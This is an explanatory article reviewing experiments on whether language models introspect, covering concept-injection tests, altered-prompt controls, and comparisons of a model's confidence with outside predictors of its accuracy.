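In one line of experiments, a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its internal activity. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues did this with short descriptions of right and wrong conduct. They calculated a score for each description from the model's activity and divided the scores into two groups, which served as the labels. The model saw some labeled examples and then predicted the labels of new descriptions. Success looked like self-knowledge because the labels came from inside the model.

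But some of the scores came from a classifier trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, so the labels largely followed the meaning of the text. A model could learn that one label goes with bad behavior without examining its own activity. Singh and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50 times with a 70-billion-parameter one, giving each up to 499 examples. They trained classifiers that used only the input layer, where the network has not yet processed the words in context, and these classifiers matched the models' predictions. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' performance fell to baseline.

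The other experiment, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicting beliefs. A prompt might assert, citing an encyclopedia, that Fiat made a car that was really a Nissan, and then ask who made it. To measure how strongly "Nissan" was present in the model's activity, the researchers took the activity at each layer and each step of the answer and inserted it into a second prompt, where the model had to describe whatever the activity represented. Write *L* for the number of layers, *T* for the number of steps, and *ψ* for an indicator that is 1 if "Nissan" appeared in the resulting text and 0 if it did not. The strength of the belief is then

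$$\text{BD}=\frac{1}{T\,L}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\psi_{i,l}$$

A ten-step answer from a 32-layer model involves 320 insertions. If "Nissan" appears after 80 of them, the value is 0.25. These values were sorted into classes, and the models had to predict the class.

Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on 450 of these cases and tested them on another 450, using 15 random splits. The classifiers saw only the stored representations of the candidate answers, such as "Nissan" and "Fiat", without the prompt. They matched or outperformed the models, possibly because common names are easier to retrieve. The classifiers had an advantage because the models had learned the task from only 30 examples. The comparison therefore shows that the information was available in the input, but not that the models used it. This means the experiment no longer supports privileged access, although the models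 may still have it.

### Injected concepts and altered prompts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test that meets the privileged-access condition by design. The researcher records a model's activity for a concept, adds that pattern to its activity during an unrelated prompt, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. Nothing in the text reveals the injection. In the version that Singh and colleagues used, *hₙ* is the activity at a noun such as "sushi", *μ* is the average over 32 nouns, and *α* is the strength of the injection:

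$$v_n=\frac{h_n-\mu}{\lVert h_n-\mu\rVert},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,v_n$$

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reported that models could sometimes notice and name an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Some models could also distinguish their own earlier output from words the researcher had inserted into it. Lindsey concluded that current models have "some functional introspective awareness" of their internal states, but called it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

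A model might pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without knowing that the disturbance is internal. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran trials in which they left the model's activity alone and altered the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." They first gave models the original two options, an injected thought or nothing. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

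| Model | No intervention | Injection | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers had only changed the text as when they had actually injected something. Without the last column, which shows this, Gemma would look cautious but capable, since it detected some injections and raised no false alarms in the other columns. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had been altered.

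Those answers are not plainly wrong, because neither option described an altered prompt. The researchers therefore added a third option. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

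The model mislabeled real injections as altered prompts almost as often as it identified them correctly. It said "injection" more often for real injections (40.2%) than for altered prompts (17.3%), but mostly because it noticed more of the real injections. When it reported any intervention, it chose "injection" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the altered prompts. This difference is weak evidence because the rates varied so much between concepts. The settings also favored the model, because the researchers had tried 50 combinations of layer and strength and chosen the one at which it detected injections best.

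In the bottom row, the altered text was in plain view and noticing a demand to talk about sushi required no introspection, but the model answered "nothing" more than half the time. It may have misunderstood the task, which would make the three-option test weaker evidence about its internal monitoring than it seems. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to separate the two interventions. They add that a model could pass the test and still not meet the second-order condition.

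### A year of injection experiments

In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reproduced existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested whether something other than introspection could explain the results. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" because other factors can account for much of the apparent self-awareness.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributed Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at detecting injected thoughts on yes/no questions to a shift toward "yes" on any question. If an injection also makes a model more likely to agree that Paris is in Germany, its "yes" when asked about an injected thought isn't evidence of detection. Researchers can check for this bias by asking unrelated yes/no questions during the injection, then subtracting any increase in "yes" answers from the increase on the detection question.

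A model could also contain a signal of the injection and still answer "no". Chat models often describe themselves as AI systems without mental states, and Shiller examined how such denials relate to accurate reports. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found a false "no" of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but its internal activity contained a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

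Kulveit also measured how much the response revealed about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The prompt raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where the maximum for nine equally common concepts is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A model that detected only an irregularity would reveal nothing about the concept, so this is evidence that irregularity alone doesn't explain the responses. It doesn't settle the second-order question, because an injected pattern for "bread" could make the word "bread" more likely without the model representing its own state. Singh and colleagues review 2026 work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models noticed an anomaly but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed common ones.

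Shiller concludes that these complications generally undermine the case for introspection, but that a definitive answer isn't yet possible. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to leading companies, and outside researchers can't examine their internal activity. Since simpler explanations account for similar behavior in open models, Shiller holds that researchers with access to the companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

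Even if a model clearly passed the injection test, researchers studying overconfidence would still need to test whether it can judge its own answers. Detecting that someone has planted the concept "bread" is a different skill from judging whether an answer about absinthe is right.

### Comparing a model's confidence with an outsider's prediction

Most overconfidence tests fail the privileged-access condition, because a question's visible difficulty helps predict accuracy. To control for this, a researcher can use another model, or a classifier trained on the text of the questions, to predict the target model's accuracy on the same questions. The target's confidence is evidence of privileged access only to the extent that it improves this prediction.

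Suppose a model's confidence predicts whether its own answers are right with an AUROC of 0.75, and an outsider that sees only the questions reaches 0.73. Chance is 0.5, so the outsider achieves 92% of the model's improvement over chance (0.23 of 0.25). The model's advantage of 0.02 could easily be luck. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two AUROC estimates, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 would require about 4,800 questions.

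Comparing two AUROCs can also miss private information. For example, questions could fall into four equally large groups, according to whether the topic is familiar or obscure, which anyone can see, and whether an internal signal is strong or weak, which only the model can detect.

| Topic | Internal signal | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Strong | 90% |
| Familiar | Weak | 50% |
| Obscure | Strong | 50% |
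| Obscure | Weak | 10% |

An outsider who uses only the topic to predict whether a model's answers are correct has an AUROC of 0.70. The model's confidence, which depends only on an internal signal the outsider can't see, also has an AUROC of 0.70. The difference is zero even though the model is using private information. Adding the model's confidence to the outsider's prediction raises the AUROC to 0.80, which shows that the confidence contains information the outsider lacks. Researchers should therefore report this gain as well as the difference between the two AUROCs.

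The target could instead do better because the outside model was weak and misread the questions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. It requires introspection to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less, so beating one badly chosen model would not be enough.

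If the target rates its confidence after answering, the outsider should also see the answer. An outsider allowed to sample the target a hundred times could measure how consistent its answers are, so a signal that only the target can access within one conversation may be available to an outsider that samples many. Researchers have to state which kind of outsider their claim is about.

Agreement between models makes the test harder to interpret. If the outside model and the target are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, the outside model can predict the target's correctness fairly well by estimating its own. Only the other 10% of questions can distinguish information about the target from information about what models generally find hard. But on those questions the outside model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so estimating its own correctness leads to wrong predictions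 about the target. Testing only those questions therefore gives the target an advantage that comes solely from how they were selected. Training the outside model on similar questions would reduce this bias.

### What outsider comparisons have found

*Masked by Consensus* (2026), a study of whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness, describes a 2025 experiment close to this control. In that experiment, a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as classifiers that read one model's internal activity, which suggests that the activity contained little private information about correctness. This matters for stated confidence because such classifiers can detect errors that a model's own ratings miss, as Cacioli found with Gemma 3 4B. A rating that conveys less than the classifier will have more trouble outperforming the outside predictor.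 However, the experiment did not directly compare stated confidence with that predictor.

Models have done better at predicting their own behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own responses more accurately than the second model did. This advantage did not extend to tasks that require reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story.

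Singh and colleagues accept that this result can involve privileged access, but they don't accept that it requires second-order computation. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model could compute the answer without outputting it, then output its second letter. This method is also of limited use for estimating confidence, because the model would still have to evaluate whether the answer is right.

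*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It contrasts Binder and colleagues' result with that of a 2025 study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. If a model could consult its own knowledge of language, its judgments should have followed the probabilities it assigned to the sentences more closely than those assigned by other models, but they did not.

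Sampling temperature is another example. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But high temperatures tend to produce odd sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model given the same prompt and sentence can also infer the temperature, and that the original model, reflecting on its own output, is no more accurate.

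Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. The experimenters trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose for 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features of a product, such as an apartment. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. When the models later reported the weights, their reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). Further training in accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new products.

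The models gave their reports in separate conversations, so they could not have inferred the weights from choices they had just made. But the training might have stored facts such as "I care about ceiling height" alongside the preferences, in which case the reports came from a stored self-description and not from access to the decision process. Confidence ratings are ambiguous in a similar way. A model could lower every chemistry rating because it has learned that it is weak at chemistry, without using any information about its state while producing a particular answer.

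Models may not know even their own general level of ability well. For a quick experiment in *LLMs don't know who they are* (December 5, 2026), Variengien asked recent models to estimate their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on an index of general ability. Access to the web and to tools for testing themselves barely changed the models' estimates. Variengien suggests that the models based these estimates more on text about earlier models, which an outsider could also read, than on their own behavior.

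### Strict and functional senses of metacognition

These tests may be too strict, since people also judge themselves from indirect evidence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behavior with general theories about why anyone would act that way. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Koriat makes a similar point about confidence, proposing that people infer the strength of their memories from cues, and Cash and colleagues hold that metacognition does not require introspection. If self-assessment requires direct access to one's own mind, many ordinary human confidence judgments may not qualify.

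Philosophers and psychologists disagree about human introspection too. Some link it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026).

The objection is a good reason not to demand direct access, but the outsider comparison is still necessary. A person who infers her confidence from how quickly an answer came to mind is using a cue that an observer who sees only the question doesn't have, so her judgment is privileged even though it is indirect. If she instead infers her confidence from how obscure the topic is, the observer can do the same. The metacognition claim therefore depends on whether the cue is private, not on whether the respondent makes an inference.

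In a functional sense, metacognition is the loop of monitoring and control that Liu and colleagues describe. To show that a model has it, a researcher needs evidence that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, stays reasonably stable when the wording changes, and leads to better decisions, such as checking a doubtful answer. The confidence may be based on information in the question, so a medical assistant that requests another test when a patient's file is incomplete would qualify. This sense is weaker than the metacognition claim, which also requires privileged access.

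The strict sense requires privileged access and a second-order representation. An advantage over strong outsiders supports only the first of these. For the second, Singh and colleagues want evidence about mechanism, which is easier to obtain for models than for people because researchers can observe all of a model's internal computations. They suggest looking for an internal feature with three properties, though even these would not be conclusive:

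- It should respond to every relevant kind of case. A feature that represents abnormal processing should respond to different abnormalities, not only to one researcher's injections.
- Later processes should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge or to change strategy.
- Its supposed content should be separable from the cue that activates it.

The confidence signal that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B partly has the second property, because changing it changed the model's rating. It is unclear whether the signal has the third. Kim and Kang found that models give more confidence to answers worded as the models would have worded them, so the signal might represent familiar wording rather than the reliability of the answer. A researcher could test this by supplying correct answers in unfamiliar words and wrong answers in familiar ones. A signal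 that follows the wording detects familiarity, which happens to predict accuracy on ordinary questions. The signal would be much better evidence that the model monitors its own knowledge if it followed correctness and predicted the model's errors better than a strong outsider can.
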